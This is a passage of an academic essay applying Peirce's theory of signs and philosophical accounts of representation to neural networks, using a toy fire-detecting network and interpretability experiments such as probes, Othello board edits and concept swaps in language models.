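Peirce also wrote that logical interpretants consist in changes of habit, and a network's habits change when the training program adjusts its weights. Let *u* be the fire unit's activation and *w* the weight from that unit to the output. The network turns its output into a probability, *p*, that the valve should open. The label *y* is 1 if the valve should have opened and 0 if not. If the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, one training step changes the weight by

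Δ*w* = −η(*p* − *y*)*u*,

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose η is 0.1 and *p* is 0.3. On a frame with a fire, where *u* is 1.4, the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.098. On a frame with the flapping tarpaulin, where *u* is 1.1, it falls by 0.1 × 0.3 × 1.1 = 0.033. If the unit is at zero, the weight stays the same.

This change to the weights has the generality Peirce wanted, because it affects how the network responds to every later frame on which the unit is active. But the activation only scales the change, and the engineer's label determines its direction. If the change is an interpretant of the activation, it is also an interpretant of the label. The weights stay fixed after training, so the activation on tonight's frame produces no such change. It seems better to regard the finished weight as the habit and training as the process that formed it.

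In *Making Meaning*, Kearney and Oxton (2019) reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from signals it receives as it acts. Their example program learns to predict how soon a robot will bump into a wall. After each step, it compares its old prediction with the signal it has just received plus its new prediction, and adjusts its weights by a fraction of the difference. Kearney and Oxton place the raw observation in the first of Peirce's three categories and the prediction in the second. In their view, neither the prediction nor the adjustment reaches the third, which they describe as applying a general notion to a particular case, such as judging that this smoke comes from a campfire and not from a forest fire.

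Their reason is that a prediction blends all of the program's past experience, so it cannot represent the wall the robot has just hit as the same one it hit 10 and 100 steps ago. This is a threefold identity, like that of Peirce's man seen on three days. They suggest that a model relating many predictions to one another might do better.

### How a state can be wrong

The evacuation message was a mistake because it depended on there being a fire. Covariation alone cannot account for such a mistake. The simplified fire unit is always active when twice the orange plus three times the flicker exceeds 2.5. If the unit stood for whatever reliably activates it, it would stand for flapping tarpaulins too, and its response to the tarpaulin would not be a false alarm. Calling that response a false alarm assumes that the unit is supposed to respond to fire.

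A stricter notion of information does not by itself allow for error. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) describe the definition that the philosopher Fred Dretske gave in 1981: a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability that it is so is 1. In the hundred test frames, 45 of the 50 frames with high activation contained a fire, a probability of 0.9, so by this definition the unit did not carry the information that there was a fire. Other philosophers require only that the state raise the probability, as the unit does, from 0.5 to 0.9. But whenever a state does carry information in Dretske's sense, what it indicates is true. To allow for error, Dretske tied what a state represents to the information it carried at the end of a learning period. The state can then occur later when what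 it represents is absent.

Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory also relies on history but gives more weight to the part of a system that uses a state, which philosophers call the state's consumer. A part's function, in her sense, is whatever earlier parts of its kind did that explains why such parts still exist. The heart's function, for example, is to pump blood. To find out what a state stands for, we look at what its consumer does in response and ask what had to be true for that response to help.

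For the frog, the consumer is the mechanism that makes it snap. Snapping helped frogs survive only when food was in front of them, so on Millikan's approach the state stands for food, even if most things that trigger it are not food. Karen Neander instead looked at the mechanism that produces the state and what it evolved to respond to. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, her answer for the closely related case of toads is small, dark, moving things.

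In the warehouse, the consumer is the part of the network that opens the valve. Fires in the training frames strengthened its connection to the unit. When the tarpaulin sets off the unit, the valve still opens, but there is no fire to make opening it useful. The activation is wrong on Millikan's approach, but it may be correct on Neander's, because the unit responded to orange flicker that was really there.

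An appeal to function also solves two problems that mutual information left unsolved. The first is which state stands for fire. If the unit were low during fires and high at other times, its mutual information with fire would be the same, but the valve would have to open when the unit was low, so the low state would stand for fire. The second is how a state can stand for something that is usually absent when the state occurs. If the engineers penalized a missed fire a hundred times as heavily as a needless soaking, training could produce a unit that gave nine false alarms for every fire but still had the function of opening the valve for fires.

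### Does training confer functions?

All of this assumes that training gives the parts of a network functions, as natural selection is said to do for the parts of animals. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that it does, because training keeps weight configurations that reduce the loss, much as natural selection keeps traits that help organisms reproduce. They acknowledge that mutations are random, whereas the training program moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. They don't think this difference matters, because in both cases an optimizing process creates a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

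The formula for the weight change supports them, because the weight grows only on frames where the valve should have opened. Training repeats this calculation many times, and each step depends on how the network performs with the weights from earlier steps. This is a reply to an objection one could raise, that a function requires past success, whereas the program calculates the benefit of a change before making it.

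*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) objects that theories like Millikan's explain what a state represents within a system that already uses its states in an organized way, but not how such a system arises. At the start of training, the fire unit affects the valve through random weights, but this effect has nothing to do with fire. The unit's sensitivity to fire and the valve's dependence on the unit then develop together over thousands of small steps. The history of selection explains why the finished connection exists, but it doesn't identify a step at which covariation became representation.

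*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) recounts Donald Davidson's thought experiment about Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person created by a freak accident. The copy has no evolutionary history, so its heart has no function in Millikan's sense and its inner states represent nothing. The equivalent for networks would be one whose weights came from a random number generator and happened to match those of the trained warehouse network exactly. The valve would open for the same frames, and every experiment on the activations would give the same result. If functions depend on history, such experiments can't establish them on their own. Developers can at least keep a complete record of training, whereas biologists have no complete record of how frogs evolved.

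*Making AI Intelligible* also mentions Jerry Fodor's complaint that selection cannot distinguish properties that always occur together. If every orange, flickering thing in the training frames was a fire, responding to orange flicker lowered the loss exactly as much as responding to fire.

Language models complicate the comparison because they go through several kinds of training. Harding notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that pretraining and later tuning have different objectives, and that it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, should also count. Developers also select among whole models when they stop using the less successful ones. An activation pattern might therefore have one function from training to predict text and another from training to answer questions.

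Still, the case that a network's parts have functions in Millikan's sense is fairly strong, at least for parts whose effect on the loss explains their weights. It doesn't follow that the network has purposes of its own, or that the fire unit has an interpretant by Short's standard of self-correction.

### Ramsey's challenge

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey questions whether a function is enough even for representation. According to Grush's (2008) review, Ramsey starts by observing that we can describe almost any system as representing things but never have to. He therefore asks what we gain by calling a particular state a representation. An answer must say what the state does as a representation that it would not do as an ordinary link in a causal chain. Ramsey calls this the job description challenge.

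Ramsey's main target is what he calls the receptor notion, under which a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* lists some of his examples: cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, cells in frogs that respond to flies, and the mechanism a Venus flytrap uses to detect prey. The fire unit belongs on this list. We can explain the sprinkler completely by saying that light from the fire raises a number and the number opens a valve. If that makes the number a representation, then by Ramsey's reasoning, as Grush reports it, an immune response represents a disease.

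Dretske replied that an indicator becomes a representation when a system uses it to produce behavior. Ramsey objected that we can describe a relay's function of switching something on under certain conditions without saying that the relay represents those conditions. This is a serious problem for the fire unit. Its training history explains why the unit drives the valve, but the explanation works just as well if we call the unit a reliable switch.

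Ramsey accepted two kinds of representation. In one, the parts of a computing system pass each other symbols for values, and we need to know what the symbols stand for to understand how the parts divide up the task. In the other, a system uses an internal model to predict what would happen, as an engineer might use a floor plan to predict how a fire would spread. He associated both with older, rule-based theories of the mind and thought that network theories had neither. Grush objects that this confuses the kind of representation with the kind of system, since systems that are not rule-based can also contain internal models. Ramsey's challenge then becomes an empirical question about what a trained network does with its activations.

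Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, answers the challenge by appealing to robust behavior, meaning behavior that continues when conditions change slightly. A squirrel may reach a bird feeder by many routes. If we describe only its nerves and muscles, we need a different explanation for each route, whereas a representation of the feeder's location explains them all. On this view, a state's function as a representation is to support a range of behavior. The sprinkler's behavior is so limited that we can explain nearly all of it by describing a reliable switch.

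### Harding's criteria

Harding offers three criteria that experimenters can apply to language models. A pattern of activations represents a property of the inputs if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if an activation could in principle misrepresent the property. She presents them as building blocks that different theories can share, not as a strict definition.

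For the first criterion, she trains a probe, a small model that estimates the property from the activations. If the probe does well on inputs it was not trained on, the activations carry information about the property, but this doesn't show that the network uses that information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) likewise distinguishes forming a representation (the step from the input to the activations) from using it (the step from the activations to the output).

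An experimenter can test whether a network uses information about a property by editing an activation so that it carries less of that information, then checking whether the output gets worse. In the warehouse, a probe might give a probability of 0.95 that there is a fire in a certain frame, which is an uncertainty of about 0.29 bits. An edit that moves the probability to 0.5 raises the uncertainty to one bit. If the valve now fails to open for some fires, the network was using the information. The edit must leave other information roughly as it was, or the valve might fail for an unrelated reason. It should also raise the uncertainty of several probes, since nobody knows in advance how the later layers extract the information.

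The output must also get worse in the expected way. Harding gives an example from one of her reviewers. After "The man with the children", a model gives "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. Removing the information about whether the subject is singular should bring both probabilities closer to 50 percent. If the model switches to "was" instead, the experimenter has changed something else.

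To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter edits the activation in the other direction, toward the truth. On the frame with the tarpaulin, the probe gives "no fire" a probability of only 0.05, which is log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 4.3 bits from the truth. The experimenter edits the activation until that probability rises to 0.9, which is about 0.15 bits from the truth. If the valve then stays shut, the original activation misrepresented the frame.

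The three criteria match Peirce's three places fairly well:

| Harding's criterion | Peirce's places | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information | sign and object | A probe can recover the property |
| Use | sign and interpretant | Removing the information makes the output worse in the expected way |
| Misrepresentation | sign, interpretant and object | Correcting the information improves a faulty output |

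Misrepresentation connects all three places in the triad because the error lies in how the later layers process the input, as if it had a property it lacks. When a network mistakes a tarpaulin for a fire, the immediate object, in Peirce's terms, is a fire and the dynamic object is the tarpaulin. The requirement that outputs change in the expected way comes closest to his demand that the interpretant be directed at the sign's object. It excludes effects unrelated to the property.

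The match leaves out purpose, because the experimenter chooses the task and decides what counts as a good output. Suppose I set up a row of dominoes and declare that the last one should fall only when I push the first. A domino in the middle carries information about whether I pushed, and the later dominoes "use" it. If a cat knocks over the first domino, I can "correct" the middle one by holding it up, and the last domino stays standing, as it should. The middle domino meets all three criteria. Harding deliberately makes representation relative to a task so that experiments can go ahead before philosophers agree about meaning, but for Peirce the task could not come entirely from the experimenter.

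Habit is also missing. Yetman objects that a representation should help explain behavior across many tasks, just as a map of Toronto helps its owner get from any point in the city to any other. He proposes four conditions that he considers jointly sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behavior related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in that behavior. The map also carries information about the ink supply at the printing works, but the last condition prevents it from counting as a representation of that supply.

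Yetman does not include the capacity to misrepresent among his criteria for representation. A map that is accurate only about highways still serves a driver who stays on them, and a perfect map leads to failure if its owner holds it upside down. He concludes that accuracy alone does not explain success, nor does inaccuracy alone explain failure. He adds that knowledge is a kind of representation but cannot be false. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds the criterion redundant for its purposes, which is understandable, since it concerns beliefs, and beliefs can already be false.

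These arguments do not seem strong enough to drop the requirement. The highway map shows that an error can be harmless, but a harmless error is still an error, and Harding requires only that error be possible. Someone who knows there is a fire has a belief that would have been false if there had been no fire. Without the possibility of error, little separates a representation from a state that covaries with something and has useful effects.

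### For the system or for its users

The remaining candidate for the interpretant is a human reader. The philosopher James Fetzer, who based a theory of mind on Peirce's signs, distinguished marks that are meaningful for a system from marks that are meaningful only for its users. He held that the marks in a digital computer are meaningful only for its users. A mark is a sign for the system itself only if it affects the system's behavior because of its connection with what it stands for. The figures in an accounting program stand for money to the accountant, but the program would process them in the same way if they stood for something else.

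*Not Minds, but Signs* (Picca, 2025) takes a similar view of language models. Picca argues that a model has no access to the objects of its words through experience or a body, so it produces signs without grasping what they stand for. The interpretant arises when somebody reads the text. Picca compares a model's output to a musical score that leaves many choices to the performer, and replaces Peirce's triad with one of prompt, model and reader. This account explains how a text can mean something to its readers even if nothing inside the model is a sign, but it assumes, without offering a test, that the internal states are not signs.

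Friedman and Thellefsen (2025) argue in *The Peircean Theory of AI* that AI systems produce interpretants. An interpretant, they argue, mediates between a sign and its object and need not be conscious, so a response that suits its context can be a "functional" interpretant. They hold that even a recommendation system that adapts to a customer produces them. They concede that such systems lack genuine reflection on their own methods and that their interpretation remains limited. Peirce's later texts support the claim that an interpretant need not be conscious. But a response can suit its context without being directed at the sign's object, and Friedman and Thellefsen do not explain how to tell which responses are directed at it.

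The same gap appears in a set of formulas by the anthropologist Paul Kockelman. A review of his book *Last Words* in the newsletter of Prickly Paradigm Press explains that he writes human interpretation as *I* = *A*ᵥ(*S*). An agent, *A*, with values *v*, receives a sign, *S*, and produces an interpretant, *I*. For a language model, the formula is

*I* = *A*_θ(*S*),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, mainly its weights. A third formula replaces these with a corporation's pursuit of profit or power. The formulas make it easy to ask whose standards shape a response. When people rank a model's answers and developers adjust θ accordingly, human values affect the machine's interpretants, but a company decides which values and pays for the rankings.

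However, the formulas have no term for the object. They describe a function from an input to an output, which applies to a pocket calculator as well as to a reader. To count the output as an interpretant in Peirce's sense, one would have to specify what *S* stands for and show that *I* is directed at the same thing.

Fetzer's distinction is also harder to apply to trained networks than to accounting programs. An activation affects later layers only through its size, which suggests it is meaningful only for users. But it has that effect because it was connected with fires during training. If the engineers had labeled the frames for sheep instead of fires, the weights would have been different. Training therefore meets part of Fetzer's condition, although the labels still came from people.

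The two kinds of meaning can also occur together, and we can partly separate them by removing the users. If a model writes a paragraph about a fire and somebody deletes it unread, no reader interprets it, and it has no effect on any fire. If the fire unit activates at night in an empty warehouse, the valve still opens, and whether it should have opened still depends on whether there is a fire.

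## What do experiments on activations show?

We can't tell from the valve's behavior whether anything inside the network stands for fire, because a device with no fire unit could behave the same way. Suppose the engineers run the network on every possible camera frame and record each answer, "open" or "shut", in its own row of a lookup table. Even for a camera with 8 × 8 black-or-white pixels, the table would need 2⁶⁴ rows, about 18 billion billion, which is impractical but finite. The table would open the valve for the same fires and the same flapping tarpaulin, so no test of inputs and outputs could distinguish it from the network. But it has no inner state that all the fire frames share, since each frame has its own row and changing a row affects only that frame.

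Behavioral tests can rule out smaller lookup tables, such as a list of the games used in training. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it encloses a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the enclosed discs then change color. The network was given no rules or board, only a list of squares in order of play, and was trained to predict the next one. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Li and colleagues then trained a network on data that left out every game beginning with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was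 still only 0.02 percent, so it was not looking up games from its training data.

Different computations can produce the same legal moves, so testing outputs leaves open which one the network uses. In Peirce's terms, such a test can at most find an interpretant of the whole input. It does not locate a sign inside the network, and the experimenter supplies the object by deciding which outputs count as correct.

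### Probes

To find out whether activations carry information about a property, researchers train a probe. Li and colleagues gave the network part of a game and recorded its 512 activations at one layer after the last move. An ordinary program replayed the same moves and labeled each square black, white or empty. A linear probe gives each label a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations, and converts the scores to probabilities:

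*p* = softmax(*Wx*),

where *x* is the list of activations and *W* has one row of weights for each label. Training adjusts *W* on 80 percent of the examples and leaves the network alone. The other 20 percent serve to measure how often the probe is right. A nonlinear probe works the same way but has an extra layer of units between the activations and the scores.

The moves determine the board state, so activations that merely preserved the moves would contain all the information about it. A powerful enough probe could then compute the board state from the moves, so a high probe score doesn't show that the network had computed it.

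Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) to detect probes that learn the answer themselves. If the real task is to identify parts of speech, the control task gives every distinct word a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs. "Fire" might always count as a preposition. The network cannot have learned these labels in training, so a probe that does well on them must have memorized them. The probe's selectivity is the difference between its two scores:

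selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

If a probe scored 97 percent on parts of speech and 95 percent on random labels, its selectivity (the difference between the two scores) would be only 2 points, and its accuracy on parts of speech would be poor evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as nonlinear ones on parts of speech but more selective.

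Control tasks can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74 percent on random labels, only 20 points below its score on the real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests indicated the opposite. Activations that identify a word already determine its random label, so the control task is less independent of the network than it looks. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as evidence that the activations encode the property, but high selectivity shows only that the property is easier to extract than a random one.

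*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies activations recorded while a language model writes out its reasoning. The researchers use probes to predict which of these activations will help the model answer directly when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting how early each one occurred. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 of their main probes still did better on the real labels.

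A probe shows only that a candidate sign covaries with an object, and the experimenter supplies that object when choosing the labels. It doesn't identify the interpretant. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that probes are tools for the human investigator, not for the network. A probe for fire observes the network from outside, like the engineer who watches the fire unit on a screen.

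### The board inside the Othello network

| Probe | Labels for each square | Lowest error at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (Li and colleagues) | black, white, empty | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear (Li and colleagues) | black, white, empty | 1.7% |
| Linear (Nanda and colleagues) | mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

Li and colleagues also probed a network with random weights. Linear probes were wrong at least 26.7 percent of the time, and nonlinear probes at least 25.4 percent. Training the network therefore reduced the linear probes' errors only a little but the nonlinear probes' errors a great deal, and they concluded that the trained network encodes the board nonlinearly.

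Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that labeling discs by color had caused the difficulty. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, so its color is an exclusive-or of ownership and turn. A linear probe cannot compute an exclusive-or of two facts that the activations encode separately, but a nonlinear probe can, and the one in the earlier study probably did. The linear result makes it unlikely that the nonlinear probe computed the whole board, a broader worry raised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

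*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests the linear probes against a stricter baseline, a board on which discs never change color. The linear black-and-white probe did worse than this baseline, so its accuracy of about 75 percent is no evidence that the network tracks flipped discs. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closed 92 percent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

The experimenters supplied the labels in both studies, but the activations limited which labels would work. "Black" and "white" seem obvious to people, and Nanda and colleagues cite them as an example of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Someone who had tried only those labels with a linear probe would have concluded that the network had no usable record of the board.

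### Editing the board

An intervention can show whether the network uses what the probe finds. Li and colleagues picked a square, say one with a white disc, and changed the activations until the probe read it as black. If *B*′ is the edited board and *L* the probe's loss when *B*′ is the right answer, each step of the edit is

*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*,

where α sets the step size. Training uses the same kind of formula to change weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the activations change. One edit was not enough, because the next layer still had access to unedited activations and sometimes restored the original disc. The researchers therefore started at a middle layer and repeated the edit at every layer after it.

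They then let the network finish and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted an error for each illegal move included and each legal move missing. Without the edit to the network, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the altered board. With it, they averaged 0.12. On altered boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

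The impossible boards are strong evidence against anything like a lookup table of games. No sequence of legal moves leads to them, so such a table would have no row for them, yet the network gave nearly the right moves. The same kind of edit also worked across a thousand different positions. Nanda and colleagues found that linear directions were enough. They changed a disc's ownership by adding a multiple of the probe's weight vector at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing a disc the same way left 0.02.

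This design includes all three parts of Peirce's account. The sign is the pattern that encodes a square, the object is the state of that square, and the interpretant is the change in the predicted moves, which matches what the rules of Othello require if the square is as edited. The experimenter supplies the object label and those rules. The edit also makes the network misrepresent the game, since the moves in its input put a white disc where the activations now represent a black one. The design leaves open whether the object is a board or just a regularity in lists of moves.

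The network seems to have more than one route to its answer, so the edits don't show that it always needs the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 it often had the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, but editing the board in the second half of the game still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. A successful edit also doesn't show that a probe has found exactly the direction the network uses. In *MetaOthello* (2026), which studies networks trained on games with different rules, a probe trained on one game could edit the board of another nearly as well as that game's own probe, even when the two probes' weights were only moderately similar.

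### Texas and Sacramento

Language models are harder to study because nobody has a program that labels every relevant fact about a text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have first identified Texas and then its capital, or memorized a direct connection between Dallas and Austin.

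The researchers began by building a second model that approximates the first, using a method that *Circuit Tracing* describes. The second model replaces some of the original's units with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers labeled features by looking at texts on which they were active, and grouped those that seemed to concern Texas. A graph of the effects among the groups suggested two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas plus "capital" to Austin.

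The graph describes only the approximation, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

The experiment involves the same three parts of Peirce's triad as the Othello edits, with Texas as the object. The experimenters supplied the label "Texas" here too, but they fixed it before measuring the effects, so it gave them a prediction that could have failed. If the features had stood for cowboys or for the letter T, there would have been no particular reason to expect that replacing them with the California features would produce the capital of California.

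The researchers report that a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin exists alongside the two steps. They got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the example shows what can happen in such a model but not how often.

*MicroLens* (2026) repeats the experiment on Gemma-3-4B, a small model with public weights. When the researchers replaced Texas with California in the activations at the word "Dallas", the model answered "Sacramento". They could also read "Texas" from the activations at another position in the sentence, but the same swap there left the answer as "Austin". A probe alone would not have shown which position affected the answer.

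### One state with several uses

A 2026 successor from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, takes its labels from the model's vocabulary. The researchers measured how small changes in a layer's activations affect what the model goes on to write, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. This gives each word a vector *v*, the direction in the activations that on average makes the model more likely to produce that word at that point or later.

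To swap one concept for another, the researchers calculate how much of each vector the activation *h* contains and exchange the two amounts. For "spider" and "ant", with amounts *a* and *b*, the new activation is

*h*′ = *h* + (*b* − *a*)*v*_spider + (*a* − *b*)*v*_ant.

If *a* is 3 and *b* is 0.5, the swap removes 2.5 units of "spider", adds 2.5 units of "ant", and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The model normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, but after the swap it answers 6. In 50 two-step questions like this, swaps gave the intended answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

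The "spider" vector might have worked only because it already partly encoded "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping intermediate concepts took effect in earlier layers than swapping answers, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer.

Another experiment tests whether one state has several uses. The researchers replaced the state for France with the state for China in sentences about the country's capital, its language and its continent, and each answer changed to the right one for China. This is the independence from any particular behavior that Ward asks for. But only 76 of 192 such swaps with countries, months, animals and numbers succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present before the swap.

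Each vector comes with a word, so the experimenters did not have to invent the labels. They still chose which words to swap and what counted as the right answer, and people had to know that "China" names China.

The interpretant also depends on the task. When the model read a Spanish passage, the researchers could read "Spanish" from its activations whether they asked it to name the language, name a famous author in that language or continue the text. Replacing the "Spanish" pattern with the "French" one changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for an author, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In Peirce's terms, when the model named an author, the pattern had an interpretant directed at the language. When the model continued the text, nothing seemed to interpret that pattern, although the model must have used some information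 about the language.

### When the inner state is wrong

In all these experiments, the researchers put the false information into the network themselves. A harder test is to start from a mistake the network makes on its own and find out whether a wrong internal state caused it. *Use and usability* (2026) requires that the state affected what followed as if something false were true. It distinguishes this from misuse, in which a state contains the right information but the rest of the system fails to use it properly.

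Models often seem to misuse information present in their activations. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the last layer found the correct answer 74 percent of the time on trials where the model gave a wrong one. In *MicroLens*, Gemma made most of its mistakes by stopping halfway, as when it was asked for the capital of the state containing Tampa and gave the state, "Florida". Information can also be missing. According to *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), the entities needed for the later steps of a question are harder to find in the activations when the model answers incorrectly.

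A probe alone cannot distinguish these cases from misrepresentation. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) shows that a model's activations can contain both the correct result of a sum and the model's wrong answer at the same time. Detectors based on the activations predicted with 80 to 90 percent accuracy whether the model had made an error. They are useful for catching mistakes, but they don't establish which of the two numbers the later layers relied on.

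A model's internal states can help predict which mistake it will make. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a transformer generated routes through a network of intersections and occasionally made a turn that was illegal at its current intersection. Just before such a turn, features for several wrong intersections were active. The turn was legal at one of these intersections more often than at randomly chosen ones. This is consistent with the transformer misrepresenting its location and making a turn that would be legal elsewhere.

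*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) provides the clearest causal evidence so far. The researchers taught language models new facts, such as a person's new country of citizenship, and then asked questions that needed the fact as an intermediate step. The models could state the new fact, but when asked, for example, who was head of state of that person's country, they often still used the old country. The researchers then replaced the activations for the country with those the model produces for the new country in the neutral sentence "This is about…". On 213 questions of this kind, the accuracy of a Qwen2.5 model rose from between 21 and 28 percent, depending on how it had learned the facts, to about 55 percent. Inserting activations for an unrelated entity or the old country gave at most 20 percent. In models that had learned the facts in a form they could use, putting the old country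 back reduced accuracy from just over 50 percent to between 12 and 31 percent.

This is close to Harding's test for misrepresentation, since correcting the inner state also corrects the output. The wrong state came from training, not from an edit to the activations, and the rest of the model processed it as it would a correct one. All three of Peirce's places are involved, and the immediate object, the old country, differs from the object the question is about. The experimenters still set the standard of correctness, because the "right" country was the one they had taught the model.

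### Orbits without forces

A network can predict extremely well without the inner structure that people would expect. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. Its predictions of their next positions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation. Newton's law of gravitation says that the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

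*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further to output forces, giving it some of the true ones as examples, and its predictions were poor. They then searched for the formula that best described its output. In one sample of solar systems it was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which neither the distance nor the second mass appears at all, and each of four other samples gave a different formula. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law every time.

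Vafa and colleagues tested Othello networks in a similar way. They assigned a random output, 0 or 1, to every board, trained a network on a few examples and checked how it generalized to other games. If it relies on the board, two games that lead to the same board should get the same output, and games that lead to different boards should often get different ones. The two scores are

*R* = *P*(same output | same board) and *D* = 1 − *P*(same output | different boards).

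A transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.70 on *R*, about the same as one with random starting weights, and scored lower than the latter on *D*. Networks trained to output the board itself often produced wrong boards that still had exactly the right legal moves. They seemed to recover only "enough of" the board to tell which moves were legal.

This is consistent with the Othello edits, which Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues scored by legal moves. An edit could score perfectly even if the network kept no usable record of discs that did not affect the next move. The object of the network's states may be only the part of the board that determines the legal moves. If the network can use those states only to predict moves, it also has less of the generality that Peirce's habits and Yetman's robust behavior require.

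The orbit result counts against force as the object of the network's states, but not against position. A planet's earlier positions can be enough to predict its next one without calculating force, and Kepler described the orbits accurately before Newton explained them. Vafa and colleagues deliberately study how a network learns a new task without examining its activations, so their experiment doesn't identify which internal state, if any, is a sign. It tests one candidate object, which the experimenters chose, and a general disposition somewhat like a habit.

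The failure may also be specific to this type of network. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that did recover the law of gravitation from orbits, after its designers built Newton's laws of motion into it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) likewise looks for the cause in the built-in tendencies that guide what a transformer learns.

### Maps that can fit anything

Interventions also have a weakness if the experimenter may choose any description of the activations. Researchers often start with an algorithm the network might be using and look for a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. In the warehouse, the algorithm might have two variables, fire and welding, and open the valve if there is fire but no welding. To test a map, the engineers run the network on an empty scene and on a scene with fire. They translate both sets of activations into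 variables, copy the value for fire from the second scene into the first, translate the result back into activations and run the rest of the network. If the valve opens, the network has behaved as the algorithm predicts. The map's score is the share of these tests it passes.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated. The proof makes a few assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations and that some activations can produce each output. They also found such maps in practice. With nonlinear maps, language models with random weights scored 100 percent on a task that requires identifying who receives something in a sentence. These models had learned nothing, so they could not have been using the algorithm.

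If every frame produces different activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the frame from them, compute what the algorithm would do, and produce activations that make the network do the same. The map then works like the lookup table. The experimenter has supplied the object label, the algorithm and, through the map, most of the computation, even though the test seems to fill all three of Peirce's places.

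The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, to which the proof does not apply. Sutter and colleagues object that this assumes networks encode information linearly, which nobody has established in general. A better reason for the restriction is that the consumer of the activations, a unit in the next layer, starts by computing a weighted sum of them, so it can read linearly encoded information in one step. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) calls the restriction a decent heuristic and adds that nobody had yet found a nonlinearly encoded causal variable in a pretrained language model. However, small recurrent networks contain nonlinear codes, so a linear test can miss something that a network uses.

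How researchers find the map also matters. In tests like those of Sutter and colleagues, training adjusts the map so that the interventions succeed. Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues trained their probes only to read the board and then checked whether edits based on the probes changed the moves, so the probes' training did not guarantee that the edits would succeed. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as the network's training progressed, so the complexity of the map carries some information about the network.

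Linear maps are not completely safe either, since *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they can pick up a neuron that has no effect on the output. Suppose the warehouse network contains a number *n* that affects nothing and a number *c* that opens the valve when it reaches 1. On the first frame (*n*, *c*) is (0, 0), and on the second it is (2, 0), so the valve stays shut both times. Now an experimenter treats the direction halfway between the *n* and *c* axes as a single feature and copies its value from the second frame to the first. The result is (1, 1), and the valve opens. The feature appears to control the valve, although *n* does nothing and *c* was 0 on both frames. Copying *n* and *c* separately would expose the mistake, because neither copy would open the valve.

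## Are a model's states about the world or only about text?

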